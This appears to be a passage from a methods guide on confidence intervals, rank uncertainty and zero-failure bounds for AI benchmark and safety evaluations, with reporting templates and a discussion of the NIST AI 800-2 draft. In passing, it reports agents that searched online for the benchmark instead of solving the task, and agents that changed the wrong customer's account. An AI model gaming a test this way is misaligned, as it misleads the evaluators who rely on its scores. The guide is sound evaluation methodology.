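Choosing the leader after seeing the results also tends to inflate its score, because the top model ranks first partly because of its ability and partly because the sampled tasks suited it. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this *winner's curse* by resampling whole tasks, ranking all the models again and measuring how far the winner's score in each resample exceeded its original score. For the two models tied at 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the estimated excess was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

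The same resamples show how uncertain the ranking is. The two tied leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 models in the leading group. Bootstrap intervals for ranks can be too narrow, though. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), they usually fell short of their stated coverage, while wider intervals that corrected for all the comparisons reached it.

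A more cautious way to get a range of ranks starts from corrected intervals for the differences between models, as in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. For example, if there are ten models and two are clearly better than a given model while three are clearly worse, that model ranks between third and seventh.

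### "Not significantly different" does not mean "equivalent"

An August 2026 reanalysis of the public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 compared all 325 pairs of 26 entries. The data covered 52,104 trials but only 89 tasks. The analysis gave each task equal weight, resampled whole tasks with all their attempts, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. It found no significant difference in 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and in 23% of all pairs.

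Treating every trial as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide, which is roughly the effect expected with five attempts per task. The reanalysis found correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between repeats. At 0.65, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.65 = 3.6, so intervals that account for the correlation are about √3.6 ≈ 1.9 times as wide as those that assume independence.

The figure for neighbours looks worse than it is because neighbours have the smallest gaps on any leaderboard. The entries from fifth to thirteenth place all scored between 62% and 67%. Most pairs were further apart, and the benchmark could separate 77% of them. The results also describe an older version of Terminal-Bench, which has now reached version 4.0. The repairs that produced version 2.1 moved some agents by up to three places.

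The reanalysis wrongly called the unresolved 23% "statistically equivalent". A non-significant difference means the interval includes zero, but it may also include differences large enough to matter. For example, an interval from −3 to +9 points is compatible with both no difference and a substantial lead.

To show that two models are equivalent, the analyst must choose a margin within which a difference would not matter, such as 2 points. The usual test checks whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin. With a 2-point margin, this requires a standard error of at most 1.2 points, even if the observed difference is zero. Judging by *OpenGameEval*, a paired standard error of about 3 points is typical for a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Reducing it to 1.2 would take more than 500 tasks, so Terminal-Bench 2.0 probably could not have shown that any two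 entries were equivalent to within 2 points.

*GameEngineBench* has the same labeling problem. It calls every pair that fails Holm's test a "tie", including Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 solved 16 more of the 110 tasks. The ordinary paired interval for that lead runs from about 6 to 23 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) sorts the top SWE-bench entries into two or three groups, depending on the correction, but states that neither grouping is evidence that the agents within a group are equivalent. "Unresolved" is a better label than "tie" for pairs that fail the test, especially with the interval printed beside it.

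## Bounding rare failures and zero counts

Safety evaluations often look for failures that should almost never happen, such as an agent changing the wrong customer's account. The best possible result is zero failures, but the intervals described so far do not work for zero counts. Suppose 10 models each attempt 30 cases once, and none of the 300 records shows a failure. Every case average is 0, so the standard error is 0. Every resample in a case bootstrap also has a failure rate of 0%. Both methods therefore give an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 300 records without a failure do not prove that these models never fail. A success rate of 100% causes the same problem.

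### The exact binomial bound

A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became implausible. Suppose a share q of all cases would show a failure. If cases are independent, the chance that n of them show none is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If q were any higher, the evaluation would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

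The *Clopper–Pearson* method extends the idea to other counts. If k cases show a failure, the upper bound is the value of q at which the chance of k or fewer such cases is 5%. If all n cases succeed, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) on the success rate. Statisticians call these bounds exact because they use the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. Their coverage is at least 95%, and usually somewhat more because counts are whole numbers.

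The rule of three also shows how many cases an evaluation needs. Observing no failures on 50 tasks only bounds the failure rate at 5.8%. Bounding it at 1% takes 299 independent cases with no failures, and bounding it at 0.1% takes 2,995. Kaur makes the same point about AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving none on all 520.

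### Thirty cases and ten models

In the example with 30 cases and 10 models, the bound depends heavily on what the analyst counts:

| What the analyst counts | Result | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| Cases with any failure | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |

The 1.0% bound is valid only if the records are independent. Suppose instead that the 10 models always fail together, on 2% of cases. A sample of 30 cases then has a 55% chance of including none of those cases, which would lead the analyst to report a failure rate of at most 1.0% when the true rate is 2%. The nominal 95% bound therefore holds only 45% of the time.

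The 9.5% bound is valid however the models' failures are related. To see why, take any case and define two quantities:

- R is the share of the case's records that fail.
- F is 1 if at least one of its records fails, and 0 otherwise.

If no record fails, R and F are both 0. If any record fails, F is 1 and R is at most 1. R therefore never exceeds F, so the average of R over the whole source of cases cannot exceed the average of F:

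pooled failure rate = E[R] ≤ E[F] = q

The exact method gives a bound that is at least q in at least 95% of evaluations. In those evaluations, the bound is also at least the pooled failure rate.

The proof requires independent cases but allows any correlation between the models. The bound applies to the pooled rate that gives each case equal weight.

Without an assumption about correlation, 10 models with no failures on the same 30 cases give the same upper bound as one model, 9.5%. A zero count cannot rule out that all 10 models fail on exactly the same cases, in which case the other nine models' results would add nothing. The same applies to repeated attempts by one model.

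The extra models do support a broader claim. The 9.5% figure bounds the share of cases on which at least one of the 10 models would fail, so it also bounds each model's own failure rate, without a correction for multiple comparisons. Ten separate bounds with a Bonferroni correction would each be 16%.

### When a few records fail

Now suppose that 4 of the 300 records fail. The four failures could all be in one case, or there could be one in each of four cases. The pooled failure rate is 1.3% either way, but the bounds on the share of cases affected are very different:

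| Where the failures are | Cases affected | One-sided 95% upper bound on the share of cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| All in one case | 1 of 30 | 15% |
| In four different cases | 4 of 30 | 28% |

These bounds are sensible for the number of cases that at least one model fails. They are also valid for the pooled failure rate, but looser than necessary, because they count every affected case as if all 10 models had failed it. When the four failures are in different cases, only one of the 10 models failed each case. The bound is still higher than when all four are in one case, even though spread-out failures suggest weaker correlation.

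An analyst can recover some of the lost precision without assuming anything about correlation. A case with one failing record out of 10 adds only 0.1 to the sum of the case rates, and no case can add more than 1. The pooled rate is therefore at most

0.1 × (share of cases with any failure) + 0.9 × (share of cases with two or more failures)

When the four failures are in different cases, the exact 97.5% upper bounds on these two shares are 30.7% (from 4 of 30) and 11.6% (from 0 of 30). Both bounds hold simultaneously at least 95% of the time, which gives an upper bound of 13.5% on the pooled rate, about half the original bound. The analyst has to choose the dividing point, here two failures, in advance. When all four failures are in one case, this method gives a bound of 17%, slightly worse than the simple bound of 15%.

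The t interval on case averages is unreliable here, although it looks much better. For four failures in one case, its upper end is 4.1%, well below the 9.5% bound for no failures. Seeing failures in one case cannot be stronger evidence of safety than seeing none. The interval is too narrow because its standard error depends entirely on that one case. The bootstrap has the same weakness, since 36% of resamples leave the case out and give a failure rate of 0%.

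### What an assumption about correlation can gain

Tighter bounds on the pooled rate require an assumption about how failures cluster. One option is the beta-binomial model, applied here to failures instead of successes. With an average failure rate of μ and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the chance that a case has no failures in 10 records is

(1 − μ) × (1 − μ/2) × (1 − μ/3) × … × (1 − μ/10)

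Raising this to the power of 30 gives the chance of a clean result on all 30 cases, which falls to 5% when μ is 3.4%. The upper bound is therefore 3.4%, compared with 9.5% without the assumption.

A quicker method replaces the 300 records in the exact formula with the effective sample size. The table compares the two methods for the clean result.

| Assumed correlation | Bound from the beta-binomial model | Bound from the effective sample size |
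|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The two methods differ because the correlation alone does not determine how often a case has no failures. The beta-binomial model's lower bounds come from an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and we cannot test that assumption when we observe no failures.

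Kaur warns against applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to an effective sample size. The formula is for a whole number of independent trials, while an effective sample size is usually not a whole number and comes from an approximation to the variance. The calculation is still useful as a rough guide. For four failures in one case, the estimated design effect is about 4, so the data are equivalent to roughly one failure in 74 independent records, which gives an upper bound of about 6%.

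Kaur recommends that evaluators report the exact bound for the actual counts and a second bound that models the dependence. For the second bound, Kaur suggests a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations (GEE), a regression method that allows for correlation within groups. But GEE does not work when there are no failures. In the study of which professionals AI models recommend, Żatuchin found that both GEE and ordinary logistic regression gave meaningless results for a group with a zero count.

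A result with no failures also cannot be used to estimate the correlation, because the records do not vary. The correlation has to be estimated from other data, preferably on similar failures. A correlation measured for ordinary task success mostly reflects task difficulty, and rare safety failures may cluster quite differently. It is therefore safer to report the case-level bound as the main result, alongside bounds for a few assumed correlations.

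### How published evaluations count

#### Recounting by template

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) studies models that give a definite answer when the evidence is incomplete. Each task was a small table with one missing value, which the model could look up with a single tool call. Bronder ran Qwen3-32B on 256 prompt templates with two random seeds each. In 33 of the 512 responses, the model gave an answer that the visible evidence did not support. When Bronder replayed those 33 conversations and supplied a missing value that undermined the answer, the model withdrew all 33 answers.

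The lower bound for 33 out of 33 is 91.3%. But the 33 answers came from only 31 templates, so Bronder also counted each template once, which lowers the bound to 90.8%. The recount makes little difference because only two templates contributed more than one answer.

Correlation between a template's two seeds would matter more for Gemma 4, which gave no unsupported answers in 512 responses. Bronder reports an upper bound of 0.58%. Counting the 256 templates instead of the responses gives 1.2%. The lower figure may be nearly right, because 29 of Qwen's 31 affected templates failed with only one of the two seeds, which implies a correlation of about 0.06. But Gemma had no failures, so its results can't confirm that its failures would be as weakly correlated.

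#### Conversations that share a customer

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to tasks from a retail benchmark and counted how often agents changed the wrong customer's account. When the lookup tool returned only the second customer, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. When the tool returned both customers, neither model did.

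The paper gives an upper bound of 7.2% for 0 of 40, "treating conversations as independent". Because both models attempted the same 40 tasks, it sensibly does not pool them, which would have given 3.7% for 0 of 80. But the full set of 87 tasks involves only 38 customers, so some of these 40 tasks must share a customer. If they involved 18 customers, about the same ratio, calculating the bound for 0 of 18 customers would raise it to 15%.

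With both customers visible, Opus 5.5 completed only 2 of the 40 tasks and GPT-6.1 sol completed 9. They usually got stuck asking for an email address that the simulated user did not have. The zero count therefore bounds only the rate of wrong changes per conversation. The rate among conversations in which the agent changed anything could be much higher.

A count of zero failures needs no upper bound when the test setup makes the failure impossible. Zhao and colleagues also tested a lookup tool that returned an account only after the user gave the matching street address. Thirteen agents made no wrong changes in 1,131 conversations, but the tool made such changes impossible when the user was truthful. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%, but reporting it would misrepresent a property of the tool as a finding about the agents.

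#### Four prompts out of 328

Kaur examined a result from Anthropic's published documentation for Claude 2, an older model. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. If the prompts are independent, the exact two-sided 95% interval for the rate of such responses is 0.33% to 3.09%.

Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. Users receive single responses, but the share of harmful responses is unknown because the documentation counts only prompts. According to the documentation, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents gave enough information to account for clustering.

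If a prompt counts as harmful when at least one of its five responses is harmful, the share of harmful responses cannot exceed the share of harmful prompts. This is the inequality used for the case-level bound, and it makes 3.09% a valid upper limit for responses too. The lower limit must be divided by five, because perhaps only one of the five responses to each harmful prompt was harmful. The resulting range for responses is about 0.07% to 3.09%.

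#### Twenty correct decisions out of 20

*DMAIC-Bench* tests whether agents stop an analysis when a preliminary check fails, but it also includes decisions where the agent should continue. Experts reviewed 20 of these. The automatic scoring marked 18 correct, and the experts considered the agents' conduct acceptable in the other two, bringing the total to 20 out of 20. The bootstrap gives no usable interval for a perfect score, so the paper prints the count in its table and reports a lower bound of 86%, which it calls unclustered.

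The 20 decisions came from 10 industrial cases, with one to three decisions each. Ten successes out of 10 cases give a lower bound of 74% on the average success rate when cases are weighted equally. This bound is the safer one to quote for new cases.

### One-sided bounds and two-sided intervals

A one-sided 95% bound allows a 5% chance of error in one direction, while a two-sided 95% interval usually allows 2.5% in each direction, so its ends are farther from the observed rate. For a zero count, the upper end of the two-sided interval is about 3.7/n, compared with about 3/n for the one-sided bound.

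| Observed | One-sided 95% bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | at most 9.5% | 0% to 11.6% |
| 1 of 30 | at most 14.9% | 0.1% to 17.2% |
| 4 of 30 | at most 28.0% | 3.8% to 30.7% |
| 4 of 328 | at most 2.8% | 0.3% to 3.1% |
| 20 of 20 | at least 86.1% | 83.2% to 100% |

Papers do not always make the difference clear. In Żatuchin's study, a search for listed names found none in 600 answers about Poland. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.61%, the upper end of a two-sided interval, while the one-sided bound is 0.50%. Both bounds assume independent answers, but the answers came from 30 prompts, so the case-level bound is 9.5%, as in the example with 10 models.

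Even that wider bound covers only names on the list. Using the other method, which did not rely on the list, Żatuchin found that the models named an individual in 31.3% of the same answers. An exact bound applies only to what the grader counted, so it excludes failures the grader could not detect.

For 33 unsupported answers in 512 responses, Bronder prints 4.75% and 8.52% in brackets. The paper explains that these are one-sided 95% bounds, which together form a 90% interval, but readers could easily mistake them for a two-sided 95% interval. That interval runs from 4.5% to 8.9%.

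A clear label gives the count, the unit, the direction and the confidence level. For the example with 10 models, it could be "0 of 30 cases affected; one-sided 95% upper bound 9.5%" or, for the corresponding interval, "two-sided 95% interval 0% to 11.6%". If the analyst assumed a correlation, the label should include its value.

The analyst should choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the results. A one-sided bound suits a safety test in which only a high failure rate would matter. Switching to a one-sided bound only after finding no failures reduces coverage. Suppose an analyst with 30 cases normally reports a two-sided 95% interval but switches to the one-sided 95% bound whenever the count is zero. If the true failure rate is just above 9.5%, the reported range will exclude it about 7% of the time instead of at most 5%.

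## Writing the report and checking someone else's

Every published interval needs a clear label, and so does every zero count. The report also needs to explain how the evaluator chose the tasks and ran the models. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a 5-point margin accounts for variation across tasks, across repeated runs of the same tasks, or both.

### A reporting template

The template below uses the invented table of 12 cases and four models. The other details needed to fill every line are also invented, including that each case is a customer-support request from a different customer.

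| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Average success rate of models A to D on all requests closed in September 2026 |
| Cases | 12 |
| Choice of cases | Random draw from all 900 requests closed that month |
| Case unit | One request, which is also one customer |
| Models | 4, each with its full identifier and version date |
| Harness and settings | Harness version 2.3 for all models; one-hour limit; default temperature |
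| Run dates | 3 to 5 November 2026 |
| Attempts | 1 per model per case |
| Records | 48 planned, 48 scored |
| Exclusions and missing runs | No exclusions; two timeouts, which count as failures |
| Grader | Automatic check of the final database, version 1.4 |
| Result | 27 of 48 (56%), with equal weight for each case |
| Interval | 31% to 82%; two-sided 95% t interval on 12 case averages |
| Bootstrap check | 35% to 77%; percentile interval from 10,000 resamples of whole cases, with the seed in the archive |
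| Sampled | The cases, along with the run noise in each attempt |
| Fixed | The four model versions, the harness, the grader and the conditions on those three days |

Multiplying the cases, models and attempts gives the number of planned records, here 12 × 4 × 1 = 48. If fewer records have scores, the report should account for the rest.

A report that compares models also needs a line for each important pair. For models A and B, it would read "A leads by 8 points; paired 95% interval −24 to 41; correlation between their case scores 0.41".

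Miller recommends a shorter format for tables of scores, with the number of questions in its own column and the standard error in brackets under each score. The format is easy to adopt, but the number of questions is not always the number of cases. In Miller's made-up example, the MGSM row lists 2,500 questions and a standard error of 0.9 points, which assumes that the questions are independent. But they are only 250 questions, each in ten languages, and in Miller's real results accounting for clustering nearly doubled the standard error. A column for the number of cases would show that there are only 250.

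### One correct sentence and three faulty ones

Most readers will see only the sentence that reports the result. For the example, it could be:

> Models A to D succeeded in 56% of 48 attempts on a random sample of 12 September requests. The 95% interval for these four models' success rate on all September requests is 31% to 82%, based on variation between requests.

This is long, but each part prevents a misunderstanding. Shorter versions often go wrong in one of these ways:

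| Faulty sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| "The models succeeded in 56% of attempts (n = 48; 95% interval 42% to 70%)." | Gives the record count as the sample size |
| "The models succeeded in 56% of attempts (95% interval 31% to 82%, conditional on the sampled cases)." | Does not name the source of randomness |
| "The next generation of agents will handle between 31% and 82% of requests." | Makes a claim about future models |

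The interval from 42% to 70% treats the 48 records as independent. With a design effect of 2.6, such an interval would contain the true rate only about 78% of the time. Writing "n = 48" beside the correct interval would also mislead, because readers would assume the evaluator had tested the models on 48 requests.

The numbers in the sentence with "conditional on the sampled cases" are correct, but the phrase suggests that only the runs vary. Replacing it with "treating the 12 requests as a random sample and the four models as fixed" fixes this.

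The calculation treated the four models as fixed, so it doesn't support the claim about the next generation. Even if a fifth model came from the same population as A to D, a 95% prediction interval for its score on these 12 cases would extend about 66 points either side of 56%. We can therefore predict almost nothing about a fifth model from these four, and a newer generation may not resemble them at all.

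### Careful wording in two benchmarks

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) test methods for auditing agents, such as predicting from a log whether a run failed. Their data include 660 customer-service runs, in which four agent models each attempted the same 165 tasks. For these, they resampled whole tasks 10,000 times, keeping the four models' runs on each task together. They explain that an interval from resampling runs individually "would be narrower than the design supports". They confirmed that each of the 376 software-repair runs had a different task identifier, so they did not cluster those runs by task.

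The caption to their main comparison gives the number of resamples and the random seed, and states that the last digit of each interval is uncertain by about 0.001. It also lists the things the intervals hold fixed, which are the auditing methods' saved predictions and the set of agent models, and the things they omit, including any variation from retraining the methods. According to the caption, the intervals "do not establish performance on unseen tasks, models, or domains".

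The part about unseen tasks is debatable, because resampling tasks is a way to estimate how a result might change with other tasks from a similar source. The caution is still reasonable, since nobody drew these tasks at random and retraining on new ones would add variation. Readers can decide for themselves because the caption states what the authors resampled.

In one of the paper's tests, language models acted as auditors, and each examined every failed run once. Resampling the runs already includes the noise in these single answers, as long as that noise is independent between runs, so the paper also goes too far when it warns that the resulting intervals are optimistic about what new answers would show.

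A benchmark can have far more tasks than cases. WARD, a clinical benchmark in *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has 4,560 tasks, one for each of 19 answer fields at 240 decision points, but those decision points come from only 40 patient histories. For a simple success rate of 50%, a 95% interval would extend 1.5 points either side if all 4,560 tasks were independent, and as much as 15.5 points with 40 patient histories.

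Ding and colleagues used the patient history as the unit of resampling and computed their intervals by "case-level bootstrap resampling that preserves model pairing". Each comparison uses the same resampled patients for both models and includes a patient only if the measure applies to both. They also disclose that they selected the 40 histories "purposively", so readers know that the histories are not a random sample of hospital patients.

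The paper is equally clear about missing output. Of the 15 models attempted, three produced nothing the grader could score, and they remain in the results table with a cross in each column. A fourth model gave invalid output at 52 of the 240 decision points, and the main analysis scores those 52 as empty answers. The paper also reports results for valid output only, but warns that leaving out invalid output can favour models that often fail to follow the required format.

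One weakness of WARD is that the part in which agents use tools covers only 10 patient histories. With so few, a t interval would be better than the percentile bootstrap. The list of model identifiers could also be more precise. One entry, `qwen3.7-max-2026-05-20`, includes a date, but others, such as `gpt-5.1`, do not.

### What to archive

To recompute an interval, other people need one row per record, including failed and missing runs. For the 12-case example, part of the file might look like this:

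| Case | Customer | Model | Attempt | Score | Status | Grader | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | B | 1 | 1 | finished | 1.4 | 7-B-1 |
| 7 | 31 | C | 1 | 0 | finished | 1.4 | 7-C-1 |
| 11 | 52 | D | 1 | 0 | timed out | 1.4 | 11-D-1 |

Each case must have the same identifier for every model, or readers can't pair or cluster the results. The customer column lets a reader cluster by customer instead of by case if one customer supplied several requests. A separate file can hold details shared by many rows, including full model identifiers, run dates, harness settings and task files. The archive should also contain the grader's code and the script that computes the interval, with its random seed.

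Evaluators should save each score before averaging. *CatchBench* prints five tables without intervals because the released results lack the necessary scores or ranks. Rerunning the scoring program would be enough to compute most of the missing intervals, but one part of the benchmark would also require a change to the program, which averaged the credit for each run before saving it.

Agent logs take up much more space than scores, but they can reveal errors that scores hide. Kapoor and Stroebl released all the logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of language model calls. Using a language model to help review logs, they found that one customer-service scaffold had leaked benchmark data to the agent, and they excluded its results, which had been expensive to produce. They also found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving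 the task, which would have appeared only as successes in a table of scores.

An archive makes a result *recomputable*, meaning that someone else can get the same interval from the same records. *CatchBench* does this well by letting anyone recompute its scores from saved predictions without calling a model. A checking program requires exact matches except in four entries, where it allows a difference of 0.005. But the raw logs are on other people's sites, so some of the results can be recomputed only while those sites remain available.

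A result is *repeatable* only if someone can run the same model versions again. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can make new attempts with it. Analysts can still use the archive to correct the grader, choose another case unit or compute another statistic. But they can't add cases, try another harness or, if there was only one attempt per case, measure run noise separately.

Even a model that still seems available may have changed. Kapoor and Stroebl found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice and kept the same name. Services that resell access to many models could also supply versions with different numerical precision under one name. OpenAI removed an option from its interface for two models, which broke several scaffolds. Models with downloadable weights are easier to preserve if the evaluator also records the software and settings used to run them.

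### A quick check when only totals are available

Many papers publish only the pooled rate, the number of cases and the number of records. That is enough for a rough check of the interval. If the models' results on the same case do not tend to disagree, the standard error of the pooled rate lies roughly between two values:

√( p̂(1 − p̂) / records ) and √( p̂(1 − p̂) / cases )

In the 12-case table these are 7.2 and 14.3 points, and the actual standard error is 11.6.

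The smaller value applies if all records are independent, and the larger one applies if all records of a case are identical. The larger value is also an upper limit. Let R be the share of a case's records that succeed, and let p be the average of R over all cases. R lies between 0 and 1, so R² is never greater than R. The variance of R is E[R²] − p², so it cannot exceed p − p², or p(1 − p). This holds for any correlation if each case has equal weight.

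The smaller value is less strict because, when models have different success rates, the true standard error can fall slightly below it even without negative correlation. In the 12-case table, the true standard error would be 6.8 points if the four models' results were uncorrelated.

A reader can narrow the range by assuming a plausible correlation. With 10 models and one attempt each, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a standard error between 61% and 85% of the range's upper end.

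The table applies the check to three published rates from earlier sections, multiplying each standard error by 1.96 to get a margin.

| Result | Margin from records | Margin from cases | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior agents that followed a vague majority: 48% of 944 decisions on 118 papers | 3.2 points | 9.0 points | about 5.5 |
| Correct decisions to stop in *DMAIC-Bench*: 19% of 676 decisions from 15 industrial cases | 3.0 | 19.9 | about 11 |
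| Answers that named a professional: 25.8% of 2,400 answers to 120 prompts | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

The studies of the senior agents and *DMAIC-Bench* both resampled cases, so their margins fall between the two limits, as expected. The margin for the naming study equals the value from records, which shows that its calculation treated all 2,400 answers as independent.

A margin inside the range could still be wrong, because the paper may have counted related tasks as separate cases. A margin below the range may be correct if it measures only run noise on a fixed set of cases.

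For a difference between two models, the unpaired formula gives an upper limit if their results are not negatively correlated.

### Warning signs

Some problems are visible without any calculation:

- The interval keeps shrinking as the authors add models. If going from 4 models to 16 on the same tasks halves the margin, the calculation almost certainly treated records as independent.
- The abstract gives thousands of "evaluations" or "decisions", and the number of tasks is hard to find.
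- A result of 0% or 100% has an interval of zero width.
- A "±" has no explanation. In *CatchBench*, one detector scores 0.824 ± 0.007, but the 0.007 describes variation across five random seeds used for splitting the data and starting the training. The paper itself warns that variation between seeds and variation between runs answer different questions.
- The number of records is smaller than cases × models × attempts, and the paper does not explain why.
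- Some rows of a table have intervals and others do not. *CatchBench* avoids this, with one declared exception, because readers tend to take a partly filled table for a complete one.
- The same inflation factor appears on the pooled rate and on the differences between models.

None of these proves that the conclusion is wrong. A model that leads by 40 points will probably still lead after any reasonable correction.

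### What official guidance asks for

The main official document on reporting benchmark results is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary.

The draft still appears to be the current version. In July, NAAIMES (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) published guidance that links to it. A list of NIST announcements, which includes a model released in August, shows no final version.

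The draft of NIST AI 800-2 recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov, a news site about the US government. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft identifies two sources of variation that add together, the randomness in a model's outputs and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It also reports the draft's warning that a statistical analysis may leave out other factors that can shift the results, such as the prompt format or conditions in the task environment.

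For a pooled rate, an evaluator who follows the draft must still keep each case's records together.

The draft also suggests that evaluators publish results for individual items as well as totals, lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and recommends qualified claims. Item-level results matter most for intervals because readers can cluster and pair them themselves.

Researchers at Princeton University, who ran each task five times in their own work, argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement and that reports should include the variance for each task. Only repeated runs can show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails different ones each time. However, spending the same budget on new tasks usually does more to narrow the interval around a pooled rate.

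The NAAIMES guidance builds on the NIST draft but does not cover how to interpret results. It notes that the number of test items affects statistical power, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility.
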